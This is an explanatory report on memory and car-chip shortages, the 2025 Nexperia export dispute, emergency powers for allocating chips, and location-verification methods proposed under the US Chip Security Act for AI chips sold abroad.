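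Three companies earned 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and TrendForce's bulletin from the end of 2025 described strict control of output. Both facts are consistent with a secret agreement, but also with each company fearing overcapacity. But SK Hynix's DRAM revenue grew by 43% in the third quarter and Micron's by only 10%, which would be odd if the companies had agreed to keep their market shares fixed. Investigators would need evidence of communication between the companies, since similar behaviour is not enough.

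In the United States, nine trade associations asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to increase capacity in allied countries, remove regulatory barriers to supply and direct more existing output to makers of consumer goods. The last request would amount to government allocation, which some countries already allow in emergencies. Senator Bernie Moreno pressed the Commerce Department to put domestic demand first in its dealings with the three memory makers. He stressed the danger to carmakers, which cannot easily change suppliers because they take a long time to approve a new part.

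The memory makers replied that intervention could "distort" the market and make matters worse. That is a reasonable objection to price caps, which would encourage customers to buy more and makers to build less. It is a weaker objection to measures that add supply, such as faster permits for factories. South Korea has less reason to want lower prices than the United States does, because Samsung and SK Hynix together earn two-thirds of the world's DRAM revenue.

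### Chinese memory makers

Apple has argued that American companies should be able to buy Chinese memory for less sensitive consumer products. The main candidates are CXMT, the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and YMTC, which makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. The Pentagon lists both as linked to China's military, though it briefly took them off the list in February 2026 before restoring them without explanation. US export rules also make it harder for both companies to get what they need for production.

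One proposal would allow Chinese memory only in products sold in China. Each Chinese chip used in these products would free a Korean or American one for buyers elsewhere. The proposal would also avoid most of the security concerns about Chinese components in American homes. However, the sales would give money and experience to CXMT, which already supplies Huawei. If CXMT used them to develop better HBM, China would need less smuggled memory, and the American restrictions on HBM would be much less effective.

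In the short run, Apple might only get chips that would otherwise go to Chinese buyers. World supply grows only if CXMT expands, which American restrictions are partly meant to prevent. The US government has to decide whether cheaper memory is worth a stronger Chinese competitor, and American memory makers oppose that trade-off.

The flash memory market gives some indication of how more Chinese production can affect prices. YMTC's share of worldwide shipments reached 14% in the second quarter of 2026, third behind Samsung and SK Hynix, and TrendForce noted that the company had become more flexible about prices. TrendForce expects total flash output to grow by 25–30% in 2027 and contract prices for all flash products to be falling from the second quarter of that year. Smaller orders from Chinese cloud companies are also pushing flash prices down. DRAM makers lost some Chinese orders too, but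 North American cloud companies bought those chips instead.

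## The Nexperia cutoff and emergency powers over supply

In autumn 2025, while memory prices were rising, a dispute between governments cut carmakers off from much simpler chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company that the Chinese electronics group Wingtech has owned since 2018, sells more than 110 billion diodes, transistors and basic logic chips a year. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester make the wafers. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packaged about 70% of the chips. Plants in Malaysia and the Philippines packaged the other 30%, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia warns of China chip risks* (2025).

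### How the supply stopped

The United States restricted exports to Wingtech in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by a listed firm, which would have covered Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, an old law that Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025) describes as meant for national emergencies. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe, but normal production could continue.

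The Dutch government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. It denied acting because of American pressure, though court filings showed that it had been growing. On 7 October, in a case brought by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares with a trustee.

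China had already retaliated on 4 October, when its commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts without a licence. The Dutch measures gave no practical control over the Dongguan plant. Li Xing, a Chinese professor of international relations, said that the Dutch "only took over an office building", according to a Reuters investigation in The Jerusalem Post.

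Ashar (2025) estimated in *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* on 23 October that most suppliers had enough Nexperia parts to last until the end of the month. Honda reduced output in the United States and Canada on 27 October and stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, a day later (The Japan Times, 2025). Nissan also cut production, and the German supplier Bosch shortened factory hours.

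Nexperia's headquarters then made the shortage worse by halting wafer shipments to its Dongguan plant on 26 October, as Reuters' *Auto Chip Squeeze Worsens As Nexperia Cuts Wafers to China* (2025) reported. The Chinese unit had resumed sales to some distributors in China, but it insisted on payment in yuan and, according to headquarters, refused to pay for wafers. Finished chips could not leave China, and now the plant could not replace the wafers it used.

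After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, China began to exempt exports for civilian use. Bosch and three other large suppliers were days away from halting some production when deliveries resumed. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order, calling the Chinese measures "a show of goodwill" in the government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

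The exemptions did not restore the supply of wafers. Nexperia said customers were still reporting imminent stoppages after exports resumed. In January 2026 Honda extended the closure of three plants in China by two weeks, according to Reuters' *Honda Extends China Plant Closures on Nexperia Chip Shortages* (2026). An export ban alone should not cause shortages at factories inside China, so the missing wafers probably played a part. Asked about low wafer stocks at Dongguan, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, pointed to the exemptions it had already granted.

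### Why such cheap parts stopped factories

Hazarika (2025), writing for S&P Global Mobility, estimates that Nexperia earns only about 5% of the worldwide revenue from silicon discretes for cars. (A discrete is a chip with a single component, such as one transistor.) Its share of units sold is much higher because its parts are cheap. Ashar found that an average European-built car contains at least 2,000 discrete and standard logic parts, up to 600 of which could come from Nexperia.

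A carmaker needs every one of these parts. Suppose a car uses 100 types of Nexperia part, and each has a 99% chance of being in stock. If the chances are independent, the probability of having all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Other companies, including Infineon, Onsemi and STMicroelectronics, make equivalent parts. But suppliers solder the parts onto circuit boards that control brakes, airbags and windows, and they must retest a board after changing a component. The German supplier Hella was considering alternatives, but testing and approval could take up to a year. Bosch bought about €200 million of Nexperia products a year and at first did not have enough substitutes ready.

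Carmakers' losses were far larger than the value of the chips. Honda estimated that semiconductor shortages would reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen (nearly $1 billion) in the year to March 2026 and its North American sales by about 110,000 vehicles, according to SemiMedia. That is around $9,000 of profit per lost North American sale, while 600 Nexperia parts would cost $12 if they were two cents each.

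### Broker prices and suspect parts

There is little evidence of what buyers paid brokers, although sharp price rises would be expected with so much at stake. One unnamed source told Reuters that the price of some parts had risen within two weeks from a few Chinese cents to two or three yuan, more than ten times the original price. These figures fit together better if "cents" means tenths of a yuan, because a rise from a few hundredths would be far more than tenfold.

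Industry sources expected much smaller price increases across the market. TrendForce's *Nexperia Export Ban Reportedly Drives 5–20% Auto Chip Hikes in Q4* (2025) reported forecasts of 5–15% for diodes and power transistors and over 20% for some high-end parts. Both accounts can be true, because a broker can charge ten times the usual price for one missing part while Nexperia's competitors raise their list prices only slightly.

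Some buyers found a legal way around the problem. The Austrian manufacturer Melecs and the American company Jabil bought chips from Nexperia in China through their Chinese subsidiaries, which could pay in yuan. Small European firms without a Chinese subsidiary had to buy through someone else.

Nexperia's headquarters said in *Update on company developments* (2025) that it could not guarantee the authenticity or quality of anything its Chinese plant delivered on or after 13 October. In a letter to customers, it singled out chips with a date code of week 42 (which began on 13 October) or later, according to The Standard's *Nexperia unsure if and when China unit will send chips*.

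Nexperia's own factory had made these chips, probably from wafers that headquarters had supplied, so they were not ordinary counterfeits. Headquarters issued its warning during a dispute with the factory's managers, and a chip from week 43 might work as well as one from week 41. But the warning gave brokers a reason to print earlier dates on later chips, which would be counterfeiting even if the chips worked.

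There is no good evidence that this happened on a large scale. ERAI received fewer reports of suspected counterfeits in 2025 than in 2024, although only the last quarter of 2025 could reflect the Nexperia crisis. Most of the known trade outside the usual channels was on the grey market.

### One name, two supply chains

By late 2026 the two halves of Nexperia were building separate supply chains. The Chinese half could not get wafers from Hamburg or Manchester, so it arranged for Chinese manufacturers to make larger, 12-inch wafers. Trial production began in July and August, and the head of the Chinese half expected the three main product lines to have a complete domestic supply chain by the end of the year, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Dutch half was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and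 at other companies' factories.

The legal dispute continued in August, when a Chinese court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) belonging to Nexperia and the equipment maker ITEC, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants over the alleged creation of a rival supply chain.

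On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's partnerships or new capacity. Wingtech puts the maximum fines at €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

Meanwhile, car chips became scarce again. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the company was "totally oversubscribed" because competitors had moved capacity to chips for AI data centres, and that the car industry was suffering "quite heavily" (Claims Journal, *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain*, 2026). The loss of Dongguan must have contributed too, since Nexperia would otherwise have had more packaging capacity.

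The split may encourage grey trade. Nexperia's Chinese half has cut the prices of some new parts, while the Dutch half has more orders than it can fill. A trader could profit by buying in China and selling in Europe. Whether those parts count as genuine depends partly on which half of the company has the right to make them.

### Emergency powers

The Dutch order was meant to keep production in Europe, and it did not allocate scarce chips. Other laws let governments decide who receives them.

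| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Use on chips | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Goods may become unavailable in an emergency | Economy minister | Nexperia, the Act's first use since 1952 | Act in force; the order could last a year at most |
| US priority orders | Government needs goods for national defence | President, who delegates mainly to departments | Routine for defence electronics | Congress must renew the law periodically |
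| US ban on hoarding | President designates a material as scarce | President or a delegated department | No known use | Part of the same law |
| EU crisis stage | Chip shortage threatens essential products in critical sectors | EU governments, on a Commission proposal | Not activated for Nexperia | In force since 2023, revision planned |
| Strategic stockpiles | No common legal trigger | Companies or governments | Mainly companies' own stocks | Mostly voluntary for commercial chips |
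| Domestic buyers first | Exports compete with domestic orders | BIS, for H200 licences | Condition on H200 sales to China | In force; a wider proposal failed in 2025 |

### Priority orders in the United States

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its orders ahead of others. An official attaches a rating to an order, and the supplier must generally accept it and deliver it before unrated orders. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so an order for a radar can also give priority to the radar's chips. Orders for the most urgent programmes get a higher rating, which takes precedence over the ordinary one. The Act protects companies from claims for damages if a rated order makes them late with another customer's goods.

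The President can also allocate materials across the civilian market, but only after finding that they are scarce, essential to national defence and impossible to secure otherwise without serious disruption. The government did not use this power in the 2021 chip shortage. It asked companies for information, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she might compel any that refused to answer.

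These powers apply only to companies that American law can bind. A priority order could require a Texas factory to fill one customer's order first, but it could not force Nexperia's plant in Dongguan to ship diodes.

Once the government has publicly designated a material as scarce, the Act's anti-hoarding rule bars anyone from accumulating more than they reasonably need, or holding stock for resale above "prevailing market prices". The government used the rule for masks and ventilators in 2020. It would be awkward to apply to chips, because in a shortage the prevailing price may already be ten times the normal one. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year, but the maximum fine is $10,000, which is tiny compared with the $6.2 million that a Singapore broker turned down for his microcontrollers in 2022.

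Recent uses of the Act have had little to do with chips. In June 2026 the President invoked it for munitions and supply chains (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). In October the administration was directing money under the Act to energy projects, including a gas pipeline (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. His criticism of subsidies does not apply directly to priority orders, but it is a reason to define the permitted uses of any allocation power narrowly.

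### The European crisis stage

The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, lets the EU declare an emergency called the crisis stage. The European Commission must first find that a serious disruption is causing a significant shortage and preventing the supply or repair of essential products in critical sectors, such as health, energy, transport and defence. National governments then decide by qualified majority whether to activate it, for up to 12 months at a time.

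The Commission can then demand information from chip companies about their production capacity and stocks. It can order some factories, chiefly those with special status or public support under the Act, to put crisis-related products first. It can also buy chips jointly on behalf of member states that ask it to.

None of this would have helped much with Nexperia. The test covers essential products in critical sectors, so a halt in ordinary car production might not meet it. Priority orders could not bind a plant in China, and joint purchasing would not have helped while the chips could not leave the country. Information would have been more useful, because officials could have used it to match firms that had spare parts with firms about to run out. The German car industry association planned its own temporary information platform for the crisis.

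The procedure may also be too slow. Suppliers had roughly four weeks between China's export ban and the date when Ashar expected most stocks to run out. In that time the Commission would have had to assess the shortage and win a vote, and factories would have had to make and deliver the chips.

In November 2025 the Dutch government listed the EU Chips Act 2.0, a planned revision of the 2023 Chips Act, among its responses to future disruptions. The original Act took 19 months to go from proposal to law. At the same pace, a revision proposed in 2026 would take effect in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, so Europe will probably face any shortage this winter under the 2023 rules. A useful revision would let officials collect information before a formal crisis begins, so they could prepare during the weeks when firms still have stock.

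### Strategic stockpiles

Buyers can stockpile chips without anyone's permission, which gives them time when supply is cut. Toyota tells its suppliers to hold several months' supply of chips, a policy it adopted after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Julie Boote, a car industry analyst, said that other carmakers had promised similar reserves after the pandemic.

Stockpiling cheap chips can cost little. Honda's Celaya plant built over 190,000 cars in 2024. If each car contained 600 Nexperia parts at two cents apiece, a three-month stock would cost about $570,000, less than 0.1% of the profit Honda expected to lose to chip shortages. The real cost would be higher, because suppliers would have to store hundreds of different parts and predict which ones they would need. Stocks of finished circuit boards would cost far more than stocks of loose chips.

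A government could stockpile standard diodes and transistors that many manufacturers use. Storing AI accelerators would make much less sense. Ten thousand of them at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, and if they lost 30% of their value each year, the stockpile would lose $90 million in value in the first year. A government worried about losing access to accelerators would do better to run them in a data centre and reserve the right to use it in an emergency.

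The timing of a stockpile matters more than its size. Buyers who build stocks when chips are plentiful encourage production and lose little, but those who start after supply has stopped take chips from factories that need them immediately. Ashar warned in October 2025 that panic buying of substitutes could prolong the Nexperia shortage, as hoarding had prolonged the 2021 shortage.

### Serving domestic buyers first

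Some American politicians want chip companies to serve domestic customers before exporting. The GAIN AI Act, backed by Senator Jim Banks, would have required sellers of advanced AI chips to offer them to American buyers before sending them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law in December. The H200 rule of January 2026 includes a narrower requirement that sales to China not delay American orders.

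These rules help domestic buyers only if the chips would otherwise have gone abroad, and they make chips scarcer everywhere else. Foreign buyers will then pay more, so an American firm can order more than it needs and resell the surplus to an exporter. If the chip needs an export licence and the exporter has none, the customers the rule was supposed to protect are now supplying a black market.

Other governments can retaliate. China's handling of Nexperia had a similar effect to a domestic-first rule, because some Chinese distributors could buy chips before exports resumed. If every producing country did this, each would have priority at the stages of production it controls and face shortages at the others.

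### Dividing 70 chips among buyers who want 100

Suppose four groups of buyers want 100 chips in total, at a list price of $100 each, but only 70 are available. The supplier can give everyone the same proportion of their order or serve the military and hospitals first. The last column shows what happens under equal proportions if a commercial firm, A, orders 30 chips but needs only 10.

| Buyer | Chips needed | Equal proportions | Military and hospitals first | Equal proportions, with A ordering 30 |
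|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 20 | 14 | 20 | 11.7 |
| Hospitals | 10 | 7 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Firm A | 10 | 7 | 5.7 | 17.5 |
| Other firms | 60 | 42 | 34.3 | 35 |

Firm A triples its order and gets all the chips it needs, plus 7.5 to sell. Everyone else gets 58% of what they need instead of 70%. If the excluded buyers will pay $204, the price in the earlier example of a 30% shortage, Firm A makes $780 on its surplus. Those buyers might include hospitals that are short of chips because of Firm A's order. Other firms will notice and inflate their own orders next time, until the supplier no longer knows what anyone needs.

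Serving the military and hospitals first removes this problem for them but increases the profit from resale. Commercial buyers now share 40 chips instead of 49. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, their demand falls to 40 chips when the price is (70 ÷ 40)², or about three, times the list price. Anyone who obtains 10 more chips by posing as a hospital can resell them for a profit of about $2,060. The Defense Production Act forbids buyers to use a rating to get more than they need, so this resale would be a black-market trade, whereas reselling an ordinary allocation may breach only a contract.

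The supplier could base allocations on past purchases instead of current orders, though this would penalise new and growing firms. It could also refuse cancellations, which would deter buyers who fear being left with unwanted stock but not those who expect to resell it. For priority buyers, officials could compare orders with the equipment each hospital or contractor is building. They could also require buyers to return unused chips at the original price.

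### The case for letting prices ration

If the maker charges the market price, as memory makers largely did in 2026, resale earns little and Firm A has little reason to lie. Companies that can wait or redesign their products stop buying first, and brokers with forgotten stock have a reason to sell it. Makers also earn more from extra output.

Higher prices need not leave hospitals without chips. If the military and hospitals still buy all 30 of their chips at about $306 each, commercial buyers get the other 40, as they do under priority orders. The government could cover the public buyers' extra cost of about $6,200 in total, and no official would have to decide which orders are honest.

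This works less well when buyers have almost no alternatives. Broker prices in 2022 implied an elasticity of 0.1 or less. At 0.1, the price would have to rise about 270-fold before commercial buyers wanted only 40 chips, and the public buyers' 30 chips would cost about $800,000 instead of $3,000. In practice, some factories would close before the price rose that far, but the government would still pay the maker an enormous windfall for a few chips. Priority orders for a short list of essential uses would be cheaper, though the same lack of alternatives would make it extremely profitable to resell the chips bought under them.

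Prices also can't ration chips that a government refuses to release. When the price of a Nexperia part rose tenfold, the Dongguan plant still could not legally export it. An agreement between the United States and China restored the flow.

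## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips are

An export licence or a priority order names the company that should receive a chip, but neither shows where the chip is six months later. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check the location of AI chips sold abroad. Its sponsors mainly want to catch smuggling to China. Some possible checks could start within a year, while others exist only as designs and simulations.

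### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, followed with the House version a week later, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

The original U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on every advanced AI chip before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Location verification means technical checks of whether a chip is in the country or building its owner declared. Licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The Commerce Department would have studied ways to change how illegally obtained chips work, which might include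 disabling them.

Later versions of the bill allow more time and more methods of checking. In July, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed physical audits and company certifications as alternatives to electronic checks. An amendment that the U.S. House (2025) published in August extended the deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version in March 2026, and in June Huizenga offered one for the annual defence bill.

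That text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. Audits, attestations by a trusted company that controls the chips, and timed signals all qualify. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and would have to do no more than its own earlier report recommends. It could therefore comply without putting location software on any chip.

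The June amendment would also let the department keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and make companies that design, sell or ship the chips supply the information. It does not direct the department to require changes to hardware, kill switches (which disable a chip remotely) or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area). It covers only chips for AI data centres outside the United States. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice.

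*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported on 8 December that a senior House Republican had released the text of the defence bill, including chip-tracking requirements. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures five days earlier (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. Congress had not yet passed them, and the final wording may differ from the June wording.

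If the bill keeps the June deadlines and the president signs it in December 2026, the department must report on suitable methods by July 2027, propose rules by September and finish them by December. Stronger methods could take until 2030, because the department would have two years to study them and up to two more to require them.

The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects the bill to create work for ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. They would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could hardly inspect the world's data centres as well, so companies or software would have to do most of the checking of chip locations.

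### Registries and inspections

A registry would list each chip's serial number, buyer and declared location, and owners would have to report any resale. Investigators who found a banned server in Shenzhen could then quickly identify its last declared owner. By contrast, Intel took up to 14 months to answer questions about its chips in Russian weapons.

Inspectors also need a list of the chips that should be in a building before they can tell whether any are missing. Avellar and Grunewald point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that BIS has records of how many chips each user has received in total, but not of how many are now at each site. Most buyers don't have to keep inventory logs for the agency. The exceptions include data centres in its "validated end user" programme, which must report twice a year.

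Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 study is a practical guide that compares ten checks that could start within about a year. Its ratings are judgements, not test results. It rates document checks low for effectiveness because smugglers can forge papers and hide who owns a company. Following every sale would be impractical because a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. A registry would have the same weakness as document checks if nobody compared its entries with real chips.

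Site inspections get a high rating, and BIS already carries them out. An inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a company has secretly moved 10% of its chips, checking 30 serial numbers at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9^30). If it has moved only 1%, the inspector needs to check about 300 for a similar chance. The required sample sizes are almost the same for a data centre with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000.

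This works only if the inspector chooses the sample and the company has no time to borrow chips from elsewhere. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the bill for calling for "periodic" audits, which a company might be able to predict. Rehman has no legal training, and the Commerce Department could still order surprise visits, but the objection is a good reason to require them explicitly. Inspectors should also check that the machines run. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly put serial-number stickers on replicas, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

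Auditors could also ask an owner to send back particular chips at short notice. Nobody yet uses these requests to enforce export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective. A company whose chips were in China would struggle to return the right ones in time, while an honest company would only have to take a few out of service. Video inspections are cheaper and less disruptive than visits, but they are easier to stage, and AI can now generate convincing footage.

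### Timing a signed reply

A chip can also help verify its location over the internet. A trusted server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.

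Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signals can have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most half that distance away:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km, because cables rarely run straight and every device along the route adds a delay. But the server has no way to separate travel time from delays within the 10 milliseconds, so a chip 300 km away on a slow network and one 900 km away on a fast network may give the same result. The measurement only places the chip somewhere inside a circle of about 3.1 million square kilometres. More servers add more circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap, but this area is still usually far larger than a building. A stricter calculation would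 use 300,000 km a second, because radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, and would give a maximum distance of 1,500 km.

A maximum distance is often enough to rule out a country. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from mainland China, so a chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China. But Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server within about a millisecond to rule out China, and ordinary network delays might prevent that.

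A fast reply shows that a chip is near the server. A nearby chip can also reply slowly if the network is busy or a failed cable sends the signals by a longer route. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away, so the server can repeat the check and keep the fastest reply. If no reply is fast enough, somebody needs to ask the owner or visit the site.

Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as highly effective and relatively cheap, because they can use signing functions that AI chips already have. They note that the checks reveal little about chips in transit or storage. This matters because Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, said it was storing its servers. A rule that every chip must respond to a check within, say, 30 days of delivery would make a long failure to respond suspicious.

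Timing also can't show who is using a chip. A licensed H200 could move from a company in Beijing to a military laboratory across the city and still pass every check. A chip in Malaysia could also pass while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, which would address renting more directly.

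### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia offers a fleet-management service in which a program on the customer's machines reports the status of their chips. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS* that the customer chooses whether to install the program and can disable or remove it. The service may help a data centre keep track of its own stock, but a smuggler would not install the program.

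A seller could make the program a condition of sale and treat a failure to report as a failed check. Nvidia's new mandatory tracking for some foreign customers is a step in this direction. Nvidia can refuse further orders from a customer that stops reporting, but this will not deter a shell company that planned to place only one order.

The industry is more sceptical in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that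 they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

The disagreement may partly depend on whether the tracking has to work against an uncooperative owner. Software can clearly report the location of a cooperative customer's chips, since companies track many kinds of equipment this way. The association's word "untested" is fairer for a check that has to work when the owner is trying to defeat it and controls the building, the network and every computer around the chip.

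### A proof through the mobile network

In November 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, proposed a check for this kind of owner. They would put a 5G radio, an encryption unit and a lock in the same package as the AI processor. Each approved data centre would have a private mobile cell, run by a licensed operator rather than the chips' owner. The chip would answer timed challenges through this cell, so the messages would bypass the owner's computers.

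The main danger is that an owner moves the chip and forwards its signals to an approved cell. Forwarding takes time, but the verifier has to accept fairly slow replies because honest ones vary. The engineers set the limit so that 99.9% of honest replies pass, and then calculate how far away a chip could be without exceeding it:

hidden distance = signal speed × (slowest accepted reply − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

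In the simulations, the difference between the two reply times was 39.28 milliseconds on ordinary 5G, enough to hide about 3,900 km of fibre. A low-latency form of 5G, designed for uses such as remote surgery, reduced the difference to 2.60 milliseconds, enough to hide about 260 km. The simulated verifier rejected every reply that came through 300 km of extra fibre. The formula gives only an estimate because it relies on a limited sample of replies.

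The engineers simulated the system but did not build a chip or try it in a data centre. The simulation had one device in a cell with no other traffic, whereas a real cell might serve thousands of chips. Their design also checks the mobile operator's records to confirm that a chip was connected to the approved cell, but they did not simulate this step. The simulator lacked some of the low-latency features they want to use, so replies might vary less in practice than in these results.

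### Licences that a chip must renew

The Texas proposal also includes a renewable licence. After each successful check, the verifier sends the chip a signed permission to run for a limited time. The chip stops computing when the permission expires and starts again after the next successful check.

PowerCATS, an earlier design that timed signals over power lines, would respond harshly to one late reply by permanently erasing a key that the chip needs to start up. If one in 1,000 replies from a legitimate chip fails, that chip has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 checks (1 − 0.999^1000). With a renewable licence, the same failure would only pause the chip.

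The verifier would report a chip to investigators if it failed nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. The engineers calculate that, if failures are independent, this would wrongly flag a chip that is where its owner says it is about once in every million runs of 1,000 checks. Failures in a real data centre often would not be independent, since one network fault could affect every chip in the building. Investigators would need to look for such faults before accusing the owner.

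A permission that lasts a week gives technicians time to repair a broken connection, but it also gives a smuggled chip a week of use. A one-hour permission is stricter but makes outages expensive. At the 2024 American rental price of about $10 an hour for a server with eight A100s, stopping 10,000 A100s costs about $12,500 an hour.

Renewable licences could deter smuggling more than any method that only reports a chip's location, because buyers would pay little for a chip that soon stopped working. This would lower the black-market price even in countries where American inspectors have no access. The effect would last only until someone found a way around the lock, which is hard to rule out when the owner can study the chip for years.

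### How the options compare

| Method | Readiness | Cost | Chips already sold | Privacy and security risk | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of serial numbers | Simple technology, but needs reporting rules | Low per chip, though every reseller must report | Yes, if owners declare them | A leak would reveal where chips are and who has them | Ask for records, then inspect |
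| Site inspection | In use | High per visit | Yes, if the owner or host country allows access | Inspectors see inside private data centres | Investigate and stop further sales |
| Timed signed reply | About a year | Fairly low | Models that can already sign | Reveals a rough location | Repeat the check, then inspect |
| Nvidia's software | Available | Low | Supported models, if owners install it | The owner shares data about its chips | Contact the customer, perhaps stop sales |
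| Mobile-network proof | Simulated | High, with a radio in each package and a cell at each site | No | Adds a radio connection to the chip | Repeat the check, flag frequent failures |
| Renewable licence | Early design | New hardware, plus losses from outages | No | An error or attack could stop honest chips | The chip pauses until it passes |

Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining several methods. Timing checks could run continuously, with video or site inspections when something looks wrong. If each visit costs $20,000 and 5 of 100 data centres fail a timing check each quarter, visiting only those would cost $400,000 a year, compared with $8 million for visiting all 100 every quarter. The government would also need to visit some sites that pass, to find out whether anyone is faking the timing results.

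BIS could share this work with private auditors, though it does not yet accredit any. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it start, because they think even the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the agency for the 2027 financial year would not fully close the gap in its resources.

These checks can't recover a chip that has already left, but an early warning can end a scheme before it grows. Company-1 bought an average of roughly $104 million of servers a month. If a failed check had stopped its orders after three months, it would have received about $310 million worth instead of $2.5 billion. But the seller would have had to act on the warning, and a manager involved in the scheme might have tried to prevent that. Sending results directly to BIS as well as to the seller would reduce this risk.

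The bill would do much less about chips that are already abroad. Under the June amendment, the requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it to or within a foreign country, so it would not automatically cover a chip that stays in a Malaysian data centre. The bill would do even less about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably brought into China, because their owners have no reason to respond to location checks from an American server.

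### Objections about hidden access

Many Chinese officials suspect that a chip that reports its location could also spy on its owner. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, or hidden ways to gain access. It also argued that kill switches in chips would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

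Supporters of the bill can reply that a timing check needs no access to a customer's data. The chip only signs a random number, and the server estimates roughly how far away the chip is from how long the reply takes. If the program handling the request is public, independent engineers can examine what it sends. The owner already has to trust Nvidia's drivers and updates, which have much deeper access to the chip than a timing check needs.

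Nvidia's warning applies more strongly to renewable licences. Someone who took over the verifier could refuse to renew them and stop thousands of chips at once. A backup verifier and longer licences would reduce this risk but not remove it. The June amendment's limits on kill switches and geofencing address part of Nvidia's objection, but they do not restrict the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers, and Congress could later change the limits. Chinese buyers may also remember that the original bill proposed studying ways to alter the functions of illegally obtained chips.

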